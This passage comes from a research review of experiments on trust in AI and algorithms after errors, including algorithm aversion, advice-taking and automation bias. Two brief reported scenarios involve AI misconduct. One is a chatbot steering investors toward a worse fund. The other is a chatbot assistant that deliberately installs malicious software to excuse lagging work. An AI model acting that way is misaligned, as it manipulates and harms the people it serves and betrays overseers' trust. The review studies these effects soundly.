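Participants in Study 3b estimated how many of the 50 states the model and they themselves would rank exactly right. The control group expected 30 from the model and 17 from themselves, but the true numbers were about 6 and 2. People who had watched only the model expected 15 from it and 9 from themselves. Seeing its errors had roughly halved their expectations of both forecasters, as if they had mainly learned that the task was hard. This doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that people learn more from a machine's mistakes than from a person's. The confidence ratings support that conclusion better. Confidence in the model fell by 0.41 among those who watched it, while confidence in themselves fell by 0.14 among those who watched their own performance.

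Lower estimates of the model's accuracy can't fully explain people's reluctance to bet on it. In Study 3b, people who had seen both forecasters were less willing to bet on the model, even though they still expected it to get nearly twice as many states right as they would. Among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

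Most participants who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human, and participants generally bet on the model only when they trusted it more. A fall in confidence that only brings the model level with the human is therefore enough to change many bets. This helps explain how a moderate and partly justified loss of confidence could produce a large change in behaviour in the student task.

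People can also abandon a model without thinking any worse of it. In Study 2, one pay scheme counted any forecast within 20 percentiles as a success. People on that scheme were more confident in their own forecasts than other participants were (3.20 versus 2.67) and less likely to bet on the model, though their confidence in the model was about the same. A user may therefore stop relying on an AI because they have become more confident in their own ability.

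Participants in a study by Dietvorst and colleagues thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a model can't learn, an error is a sign that it will make more. The researchers suggested that convincing people that models can learn might reduce aversion, but they did not test this. The belief that models can't improve is often out of date for today's AI, since developers replace models every few months. Evidence that a newer version is better is a good reason to discount an old error, provided the user knows which version made it.

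### When people keep the algorithm

The 2015 bet was all or nothing. In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use a model when they could change its forecasts. They asked 288 people to forecast school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told everyone in advance that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of the participants who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust every forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount.

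Participants in this study had not yet seen the model make an error. They were told it was imperfect, and their rate of use was low, so some of what looks like a reaction to seeing errors may be reluctance to hand over the decision completely.

People allowed to adjust the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles moved them by 4.7 on average. They also forecast more accurately and earned more than the all-or-nothing group, mostly because more of them used the model. In a later experiment in the same paper, allowing only very small adjustments encouraged people to use the model about as well as allowing large ones. In another, people who could adjust the forecasts did not lose confidence in the model after seeing it err, and were more willing to keep using it.

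This favors AI tools whose output people can edit, including nearly all chatbots. A lawyer who finds a clumsy sentence in a draft can fix it and keep the rest. The kind of aversion reported in 2015 seems more likely when a person must accept a system's decision without changing it, as a patient might have to with an automated diagnosis.

The size of the error also matters. *Algorithm Aversion* did not establish how large a model's advantage must be for people to keep using it. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* examined a related question by telling participants how large a forecaster's past error had been. Aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error got smaller or the human's got larger, and participants did not abandon the AI when both had the same past error. They turned away from the AI when its error was larger than they expected from a human, but not when it was only larger than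 they expected from an AI.

On that account, people compare the two forecasters fairly sensibly. This explains the group in the 2015 studies that watched only the model, because they had to imagine the human's errors and greatly underestimated them. It explains less well why people who saw both forecasters, and could compare them directly, still turned away from the more accurate one. One possible reason is that they had to remember and add up 15 separate misses, which is harder than comparing average errors.

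In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) used a bet much like the original one and found no aversion. Young adults tied their earnings to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns but had no strong preference about who earned them. Returns in money may be easier to compare than distances in percentiles, and investors may expect any fund to have bad months. Either could make a single loss less damaging to trust.

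Some experiments find the opposite of aversion, which Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made a numerical estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. They moved further towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labelled as coming from people. This contradicts the 2015 studies less directly than the names suggest, because these participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. The 2015 control groups, who hadn't either, were also more confident in the model than in the human. Appreciation was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as participants did in most of the 2015 studies.

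### Preferring human advice, following the machine's

Recent experiments suggest that people's choice of adviser does not always match whose advice they take. In November 2026, the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, of City St George's, University of London, published three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. According to Antipov (2026), writing in Russian in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most preferred a person. With real money at stake, they then decided how much to invest, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount.

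In all three experiments, people moved about as far towards the AI's advice as towards the human's. In one experiment that also measured trust, participants who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less. Musso and Kappes think people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation seems useful.

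An earlier poster on two experiments by the same pair gives more detail of the method. Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, measured influence as the weight of advice,

(final amount − first amount) ÷ (advised amount − first amount).

In the first experiment, people gave the advice an average weight of 0.43, which is like planning to invest £100, being advised to invest £200 and settling on £143. On a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI adviser) to 100 (strong preference for a human one), the average answer was 57. Such a slight preference may be a weak test. People with strong preferences did take more advice from the kind of adviser they favoured.

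Other studies have found a similarly slight preference for human advisers, and a similar gap between people's opinions of an AI adviser and of its advice. Participants in *Robo-investment aversion* (2020) chose human stock advice 57.3% of the time, even though the researchers had told them that humans and computers performed about equally well. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, participants rated advisers as less competent when they knew the advisers were AI, but did not rate the recommendations any lower.

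People can also trust an AI more than a person without being more influenced by its advice. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations were similar in all three conditions, so neither kind of advice seems to have had much effect.

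The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates studies in which people judge advice as bystanders from those in which they must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the City St George's result. The results may differ partly because researchers count different things as a decision. Saying whether one would follow an adviser is closer to stating a preference than changing a sum of money is. But a pooled result deserves weight against a few investment experiments, so it is too early to conclude that a preference for human advice never affects behaviour.

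These findings concern labels and general attitudes. The City St George's experiments were not designed to show people an AI error and measure their response, so they don't overturn the 2015 finding. But they do challenge the idea that distrust protects people. A user can say they distrust AI, perhaps because of a silly mistake they saw online, and still be swayed by its next recommendation.

Musso and Kappes did not assess whether the advice was good, so following it may have been wise or foolish. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) instead had people choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. Telling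 participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in the sale did not weaken its influence, and human advisers with a financial incentive were less persuasive. These participants needed to be better at telling good advice from bad, and a lower opinion of AI in general might not have helped them do that.

### From a single bet to continuing oversight

The participants' choice in 2015 was much like that of a hospital that tries diagnostic software for a month, sees every miss and then votes on whether to buy it. Given the studies, the hospital has good reason to worry that staff will reject software that outperforms them, especially if its advantage is small and the misses are easy to remember.

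Overseers usually work with a system that someone has already adopted, and they must accept, check or reject each output as it comes. Participants in the 2015 studies, by contrast, could not check a forecast before relying on it or change their bet after placing it. They also got no feedback during the rounds that counted, so the studies can't show how long distrust lasts or whether a run of good forecasts would have repaired it.

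The bet also could not reward good judgement about individual cases. Choosing the human for all ten rounds was a mistake because the model was better on average, but an overseer who overruled the model only where it was wrong would beat both options. The 2018 experiments come closer to this kind of oversight because people could change some forecasts and leave others alone. Those allowed to overrule ten of the 20 forecasts overruled 8.5 on average. In the experiment that gave people feedback, those with limited power to adjust the forecasts did better over time than those with unlimited power, which suggests that many of the larger changes made the forecasts worse. Being free to adjust a system's outputs persuades people to keep using it after it errs, but can also let them make good outputs worse.

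In a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants made a forecast in each round that counted, then saw the model's number and guessed whether it or their own was closer to the truth. Those guesses could show whether people who had watched the model err had become better at spotting its bad forecasts or just more willing to doubt all of them. The researchers treated the measure as exploratory and left it out of their analysis.

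## The same mistake by a person and by a machine

In the 2015 bets, the model and the human forecasters made different mistakes, so people may have been reacting to the mistakes or to who made them. Other researchers separate the two by keeping the mistake the same and changing only its stated source. When researchers tell people about the mistake, people are usually quicker to give up on a machine than on a person. But when people have to correct the mistake themselves, an AI label can have the opposite effect.

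### One error with two labels

Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, recruited 880 people to read about John, who had missed out on a job or a mortgage because of a wrong decision. Some read that an algorithm had made it, others that a human recruiter or loan underwriter had. After dropping people who failed attention or memory checks, the researchers compared the reactions of 709 participants on scales from 1 to 5:

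| Reaction | Algorithm erred | Person erred |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake is acceptable | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| The decision-maker is to blame | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| The decision-maker should be forgiven | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| Improve the algorithm / train the person | 4.64 | 4.17 |
| Stop using the algorithm / fire the person | 3.38 | 2.44 |

People blamed the algorithm less but also forgave it less. Renier and colleagues explain this by saying that people mostly reserve both blame and forgiveness for other people. The largest gap, in the last row, is hard to interpret because a person who is fired loses their livelihood, which has no equivalent when software is switched off. The gap in acceptance is a fairer comparison, and it is only about a third of a standard deviation.

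Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol measured behaviour, rather than opinions about a story, in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2017). Their participants made 14 forecasts for managing operating theatres, such as how long surgery would take, with advice from either a person or a computer. About halfway through, everyone got one piece of bad advice. Those advised by the computer then reduced their use of the advice significantly more than those advised by a person. Participants had no general preference for human advice, so the difference seems to come from the mistake. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller did not confirm algorithm aversion when 87 people made a series of forecasts after bad advice, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect.

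Companies may benefit from blaming the software. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, studied how consumers respond to a brand after a harmful error. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), people were more forgiving when an algorithm had failed than when a human had. This fits the lower blame in Renier and colleagues' experiment. People in that experiment were also about as willing to keep using the company whether a person or an algorithm had erred, so customers who want the software removed may still stay with the company.

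It can be reasonable to react differently to the same mistake from a person and from a machine, because the mistake can be evidence of different things. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that human errors cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing. They argue that a language model's errors are spread more evenly across topics and come with full confidence. A later test by Kelly and colleagues suggests that they overstate how even the spread is, since models were clearly weaker at some kinds of question, such as counting objects. But a user who doesn't know where a model is weak has some reason to become more cautious about everything it does after seeing one mistake.

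### Expecting machines to be near perfect

The psychologist Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people expect automation to be nearly perfect, so its errors stand out. Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann (2007) added that people expect other people to be imperfect and judge them more leniently. On this account, people lose more trust in a machine than in a person who makes the same mistake because they expected more of the machine.

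Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability*, tested this with a simulated luggage-screening task. Participants got advice from a person or an automated aid, each described as an expert or a novice. They depended more on the "novice" aid than on the "novice" person. But once the "expert" aid made errors, reliance on it dropped significantly compared with reliance on the "expert" person, as the theory predicts, since people should expect the most from an expert machine. Yet participants' trust ratings stayed higher for automation than for humans throughout, even when they relied less on the "expert" aid.

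More direct measurements of expectations give the theory less support. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* asked people how many errors they thought algorithms and human experts make, and found no general difference (p = 0.71). People expected a hiring algorithm to overlook 4.6 fewer suitable applicants per 100 than a human would, but an algorithm that recognises healthy behaviour to do one or two points worse than a human. The control groups in the 2015 studies were also far from expecting a perfect model.

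"Expecting" perfection can also mean demanding it. People may predict that a machine will make mistakes and still think it shouldn't. If this demand drives their reactions, correcting their predictions may not make them more forgiving. Renier and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm performed better than humans, and others that it performed about as well. This made no significant difference to how acceptable they found the mistake (p = 0.52) or how bad they felt about it (p = 0.90), although higher expectations should have made both reactions harsher.

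### Believing that machines do not learn

Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that people would be more forgiving of a model that can learn, and Berger and colleagues tested this in a 2021 study. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) summarise the research as showing that reliance on an algorithm falls more after an error than reliance on a human does, unless the algorithm can learn.

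*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* provides some indirect support. Its participants used a system presented as either "AI" or an "algorithm", in tasks about stocks or cryptocurrency, and saw the "algorithm" as much more mechanical and repetitive. After the system made a mistake in the seventh round, trust averaged 67.1 for the "AI" and 62.7 for the "algorithm". The difference is small, though it remained after the researchers controlled for trust in the previous round. "AI" may also sound more capable, whether or not people think it learns.

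The belief is also partly right, since a clerk who hears about a mistake can avoid it the next day, while software will usually repeat it until someone fixes the software.

### When one machine's error counts against others

In 13 studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise a person's failure to other people. They call this "algorithmic transference".

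One study used the true story of a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care fell from 56 hours to 32 after a recalculation. Some of the 205 participants read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and the others read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same size in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans and among 202 people with a technology background.

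The researchers' explanation is that people see algorithms as more alike than humans. In another study, participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7 and of people at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. Knowing more about AI did not significantly reduce the effect. The best test of the explanation told some participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had very little in common:

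| What participants read | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about variety | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The algorithms or people have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The gap nearly disappeared when people had this information, though it should have remained if they disliked algorithms in general. The gap matters in practice because people who distrust a failed system may also avoid services that use a different one. In a study of 201 people who were pregnant or had a child under 18, some read about an algorithm's failure and were told that another algorithm would calculate their family benefits. They were more reluctant to apply, averaging 3.97 out of 7, than those who read about a person's failure and would have a person calculate their benefits, who averaged 2.93.

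How far distrust should spread depends on whether the systems share their flaws. Suppose 10% of benefit calculators have a serious flaw, and there is a chance r that two states use the same software. Once one state's software turns out to be flawed, the chance that the other state's is flawed too is

r + (1 − r) × 10%.

The figure is still 10% if the systems are certainly unrelated, and 55% if there is an even chance that they are the same. Two clerks never share software in this sense, though they may share bad training. So it is sensible to worry more about a second algorithm than about a second clerk, unless you know that the algorithms are different. People who blamed GPT-6 for voice mode's miscount in effect set r too high.

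Everyone in these studies read about a failure. Without a comparison group that didn't, we can't tell how much the story changed people's expectations and how much they already expected algorithms to do worse. Participants in some of the studies were told that 35–40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate, which should narrow any difference in starting beliefs but may not remove it.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) compared reactions to the same act by a person and by a machine, though the act was deliberate wrongdoing rather than a mistake. In the first experiment, 720 people read about a chatbot or human assistant that either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. The misconduct made people think worse of chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, with no significant difference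 between the two. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants were asked about all AIs or all humans. This time the misconduct affected opinions only of AIs.

The second result is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. "All humans" includes the participants and everyone they know, so one bad assistant shouldn't change their view of that group much. Most people have far less experience to weigh against a bad story about AI. The first result is a problem for a strong version of algorithmic transference, because the asymmetry did not appear in a proper comparison between equally narrow groups. The strong version may still hold for incompetence, which people could see as a more general feature of software than malice.

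### Greek teachers and the harsh grade

In all these experiments, the researchers pointed out the failure, but overseers have to decide for themselves whether an output is wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied this decision with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, with a grade of 5 out of 10 from either a human colleague or an AI system, and then gave their own grade.

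The suggested grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw a grade that was too harsh, because the student had four of the five answers right and deserved an 8. Others saw one that was too lenient, because the student had only one right and deserved a 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair grade without finding any hidden mistakes.

The paper doesn't report how many teachers corrected the grade. It gives the average distance between their grade and the fair one, which would be 3 points if everybody left the 5 alone. The last column below converts this into the share of the error that teachers removed:

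| Suggested grade | Stated source | Average distance from the fair grade | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | Colleague | 1.384 | 54% |
| Too harsh | AI | 1.584 | 47% |
| Too lenient | Colleague | 1.930 | 36% |
| Too lenient | AI | 1.813 | 40% |

When teachers were shown a grade that was too harsh, their final grades were further from the fair grade, on average, if they thought the harsh one came from AI. The raw averages differ by 14%. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subject and region, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says that teachers were less likely to correct the AI's harsh grade, but an average distance can't show this, because it would also be larger if teachers raised the 5 by less.

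For lenient grades, the difference between the AI and colleague labels was not significant. Teachers may still have treated the two differently, because the confidence interval runs from 0.63 points closer to the fair grade under the AI label to 0.41 points further away. That range includes differences as large as the one for harsh grades, in either direction. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

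The label also mattered less than the suggested grade. In every condition, teachers left roughly half or more of the error uncorrected, even though they had the correct answers in front of them. Some may have given credit for effort or been reluctant to give a child 2 out of 10. But many seem to have started from the suggested 5 and adjusted too little, whatever its label.

It is unclear why teachers deferred more to the AI's harsh grades than to a colleague's. Megalokonomou argues that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence, and in the paper's analysis, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient grades, so it is hard to see how perceived ability would make them defer to the AI more. They also gave these ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying what they had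 just done.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Teachers were sceptical about letting AI grade, averaging −1.03 on a scale of willingness from −5 to +5, but their general doubts did not make them more resistant to a particular output. The same was true of the investors who preferred human advisers but followed the AI's advice.

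A teacher grading a real student might take more care than one filling in a seven-minute survey for a €0.50 donation to charity. But teachers grading real students would rarely have a list of which answers were right.

### How both reactions can be true

A machine's mistake can cost it more trust than a person's, even if people are less likely to correct the machine. The two reactions happen at different stages. A mistake can cost trust only if someone recognises it, so

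average trust lost per mistake = chance of recognising it × trust lost when recognised.

Suppose trust in a machine falls by 20 points when people recognise one of its mistakes, and trust in a person falls by 10. If people recognise 40% of the machine's mistakes and 90% of the person's, the average loss per mistake is 8 points for the machine and 9 for the person. People would react twice as strongly to each machine mistake they recognised, but the machine would still lose slightly less trust per mistake, and a larger share of its mistakes would go unnoticed.

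The teachers probably found it harder to challenge the mistake than to see it. They had the answer key, but may have wondered whether a strict grade reflected some standard they had missed. People who wonder this give the AI's output the benefit of the doubt before anyone has called it a mistake. Renier and colleagues removed that doubt by telling participants that the decision about John was wrong. In monitoring tasks, automation bias can also stop people from noticing a problem.

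The teacher experiment can't show whether the AI label made teachers worse at telling right grades from wrong ones. Every suggested grade was wrong, so there were no correct grades for them to change by mistake. The label may have made teachers less willing to change grades, or at least to raise them. If so, they might also have left more of the AI's correct grades alone if there had been any, which would have been a benefit.

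The public may expect more of human oversight than these teachers provided. In another of Longoni and colleagues' studies, people who had read about one state's failed algorithm rated the chance that another state's algorithm would err at 5.39 out of 7. The rating was only 4.30 when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help, about the same as for a person working alone. So adding a human reviewer can stop distrust from spreading, even if the reviewer catches few errors.

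Yet in its summary, the American Marketing Association advises companies to mention technological rather than human supervision after an algorithm has caused harm. The two findings are compatible if a human supervisor makes people expect fewer errors but also gives them someone to blame when an error happens.

### When AI catches a person's mistake

AI systems also check people's work, so users increasingly see human mistakes that a machine has caught. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students getting help with a course schedule from a human adviser. In half of the versions, the adviser at first missed an invalid course. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

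The mistake still did a lot of damage. Without any AI, average trust in the adviser was 84.6 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 63.9 when there was one. That is a useful corrective to the idea that people simply forgive human error. Willingness to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7, also fell:

| How the mistake came to light | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
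| Adviser checked the rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| Adviser asked the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI warned automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

The drop in trust was smallest with automatic warnings, but the way the AI intervened had no significant main effect on trust and did not significantly change how much the mistake reduced it. Each condition had fewer than 30 people, so the study could have missed a small or moderate benefit. Participants also did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake. They had little basis for judging it because it was always right and gave no reasons, so the study can't show how they would have divided the blame if the AI had missed the mistake too.

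When the adviser asked for an AI check and it exposed a mistake, trust in the adviser was 16 points lower than when there had been no mistake. This suggests that advisers who depend on clients' good opinion have a reason to run such checks without clients seeing them, or to skip them.

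## Which errors cost the most trust

Other experiments keep the machine the same and vary its mistakes. They compare participants who see it fail at an easy task with those who see it fail at a hard one, or participants who see one failure with those who see nine. Failures at easy tasks are the most relevant here, because small visible errors, such as a miscounted letter, usually occur on tasks people find easy.

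### Failing at what people find easy

Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson (2006) asked people to detect targets with help from an automated aid. In their first study, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. People who had seen it miss easy targets trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, even though their aid missed no targets on those trials and the other group's aid did.

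The aid's misses on easy trials also made participants more willing to report a target, and this change made them perform worse overall than the group whose aid failed only on difficult trials.

In the second study, the aid made errors either only on difficult trials or on easy ones too, and the errors were either missed targets or false alarms. Errors on easy trials again did more damage, while misses and false alarms had similar effects. That similarity is a little surprising, since a miss gives people reason to doubt the aid when it is silent, and a false alarm gives them reason to doubt it when it sounds. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of imperfect warning systems, treats misses and false alarms as affecting people's dependence differently. The similar effects make more sense if people were forming a general opinion of the aid's competence.

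Madhavan and colleagues propose that when an aid fails at easy tasks, people infer that it must also fail at hard ones. This is also the reasoning of the Ability Model.

Errors on easy tasks may also damage trust more just because people notice more of them. On a difficult trial, someone who can't find a target can't tell whether the aid has missed one. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity in people watching automated agents, argues that an easy task makes the machine's error stand out. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to make failures on easy and hard tasks equally visible.

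Dreyfuss and Raux had 911 people try ten school maths problems each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved them. ChatGPT had solved 82% of the full set, and did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy. Participants overestimated its success on the easiest problems, expecting about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, expecting about 65%.

The researchers then showed participants ChatGPT's answer to one more problem, marked right or wrong, and asked how likely it was to have solved a different, hard problem. Failing an easy problem, which about 9% of people got wrong, lowered expectations more than failing a hard one, which about 77% got wrong. Based on Dreyfuss and Raux's estimate of the effect of each point of difficulty, the difference was about 5 percentage points.

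When participants judged another person instead of ChatGPT, the same calculation gave about 11 points. So people apply their own sense of difficulty to AI too, but the effect is roughly half as large. The effect was larger when ChatGPT succeeded, with a solved hard problem raising expectations of it by about 13 points more than a solved easy one. By this measure, an impressive answer raises trust more than a silly mistake lowers it.

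A mistake can also look silly because no person would have made it. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice and sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to fit the seat is as useless as a recommendation of baby food, but the baby food answer is much stranger because it is harder to see how the misunderstanding arose.

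The researchers paired real conversations whose answers parents had rated equally useless, but one much less reasonable than the other. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents either the reasonable failures or the unreasonable ones. Trust fell 75% further after the unreasonable failures. Of the parents who saw those, 39% chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use Dewey, but that is about 20 people in total, so the choice of link is better evidence. Most of Dewey's answers were good, so these parents were turning down a useful tool because its rare failures were unreasonable.

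### A test with money at stake

Jacy Reese Anthis, Hannah Cha and colleagues expected that errors on easy tasks would also discourage people from using generative AI. In their preregistered experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork or loop. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

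Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool attempt each one, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded. They used the tool only if their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, which they then paid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what an attempt is worth to them.

The average bid fell with the number of errors, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks had much less effect. The average bid was $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.161).

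Even the response to the number of errors was weak. To someone who cares only about average winnings, a 90% chance of $0.50 is worth $0.45 and a 50% chance is worth $0.25, a difference of 20 cents. The actual bids differed by six cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool in this phase, so they may have expected it to succeed less often than when they were watching. But if such doubts had lowered every bid by the same 40%, the five-error group would have bid $0.15, not $0.21. Biswas and colleagues also found that people's beliefs changed less than the evidence warranted.

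The result seems to contradict the earlier studies, but the conflict may be small. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, an easy failure lowered the probability by about 5 points more than a hard one did, and 5 points of probability on a $0.50 reward are worth about two and a half cents. Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about five cents. They estimated a difference of one cent, with a standard error of about one cent, so a true effect of two and a half cents is still possible.

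Averaging may also hide changes in the bids. A participant who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams should have bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, which could leave the average unchanged.

Anthis and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on two features of a pattern of errors. Alignment is whether the pattern matches what the user expected, and clarity is how sure the user can be about what the tool can and can't do. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people don't mind because they know its limits. In the diagram experiment, participants didn't expect the tool to fail at simple diagrams, but the pattern was easy to learn because they saw the tasks in order of difficulty, or in reverse, and then got a summary of the results. When the tool made five easy-task errors, the pattern was especially clear, since it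 failed the simpler half of the tasks and succeeded at the harder half.

If this is right, the errors that put people off are those in which they can see no pattern. The experiment did not test that, because it varied only which tasks went wrong. To test it, Anthis and colleagues suggest tying failures to something obscure, such as unusual characters in the labels, or making them random. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in only some words is probably closer to these cases than to the diagram tool.

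Two other results suggest that easy-task errors still matter to some extent. Participants' survey ratings of how useful they expected AI to be fell further after easy-task errors (p = 0.036), so these errors may have reduced trust somewhat without changing reliance. And among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy-task errors bid less than those who saw five hard-task errors. They also bid about nine cents less than better-informed participants who had seen the same easy-task errors. Anthis and colleagues found the bidding differences in an exploratory analysis, so they need to be replicated, but they make sense because people who have already read about chatbots making spelling mistakes have less reason to be shocked by one.

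### Trust from one answer to the next

Most of these experiments measured trust or reliance after participants had seen the errors. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured trust after every answer. Its 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. They chose one, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was right, which also revealed whether the aid had been right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

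| User's first choice | Aid | User's final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the user's choices were the same, a failure changed trust about three times as much as a success did (3.7 versus 1.2, and 4.2 versus 1.6).

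Suppose a user's trust is at 70, and bad advice from the aid leads them to abandon a right answer. Trust drops to 65. It then rises by 1.2 points each time the aid agrees with a correct choice, so it takes five successes to bring trust back above 70. If the user had ignored the bad advice, trust would have dropped only to 66.3, and four successes would have been enough. If the aid had then led the user from wrong answers to right ones, two successes would have been enough.

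These averages also give a rough idea of how reliable an aid must be to keep people's trust. An aid that is right 80% of the time succeeds four times for each failure, which is just about enough to keep trust steady in the worst case. Trust should rise at 90% reliability and fall at 70%. By the last trial, average trust was 82 for people whose aid was 90% reliable, 74 at 80% and 57 at 70%.

This asymmetry, which researchers often call a negativity bias, could be a rational response to evidence. Under the Bayesian formula, if a person thinks an aid is right with probability p, a failure should move that belief p ÷ (1 − p) times as far as a success does. That is three times as far at 75% and four times at 80%. The asymmetry in the ratings is no greater than that, although a trust rating isn't quite an estimate of accuracy. The formula also implies that failures should weigh much more heavily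 against an aid that is right 90% of the time than against one that is right 70% of the time, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes. With only about 25 people at each level, they could have missed one.

Trust also depends on an error's outcome, which is harder to justify. When users had first chosen correctly, bad advice lowered their trust by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 points if they didn't (p = 0.01), though the advice was equally wrong in both cases. People therefore partly forgive harmless errors, which may be why they can laugh at a miscounted letter and carry on. Overseers who do the same will undervalue near misses, which are as informative about the system as failures that hurt someone.

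Whether the user could have answered correctly alone made less difference. A failure that ended in a wrong answer lowered trust by 5.0 points if the user had been right at first and by 4.2 if not, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). A trial that a person gets right alone is easy for that person, so this is another small and uncertain extra penalty for failing at easy tasks.

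*Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* reports a different order. In the experiment, 35 students each did 60 trials of a task that involved rotating shapes in their heads, and an automated aid confirmed or contradicted the answers they picked. Trust fell most when the aid confirmed a wrong answer, and second most when it contradicted a right one. This may be because people usually stay wrong when the aid falsely reassures them, but can keep a right answer that it disputes.

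The paper compares the aid to a pharmacy system that checks whether a bottle holds the right pills. In the experiment, students found out when the aid had misled them. A pharmacist who fills a bottle with the wrong pills and gets a false confirmation may never find out, or may find out only after a patient is harmed. So the error that reduced trust the most in the laboratory may not reduce it at all at work, because it goes unnoticed.

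### After several confident mistakes

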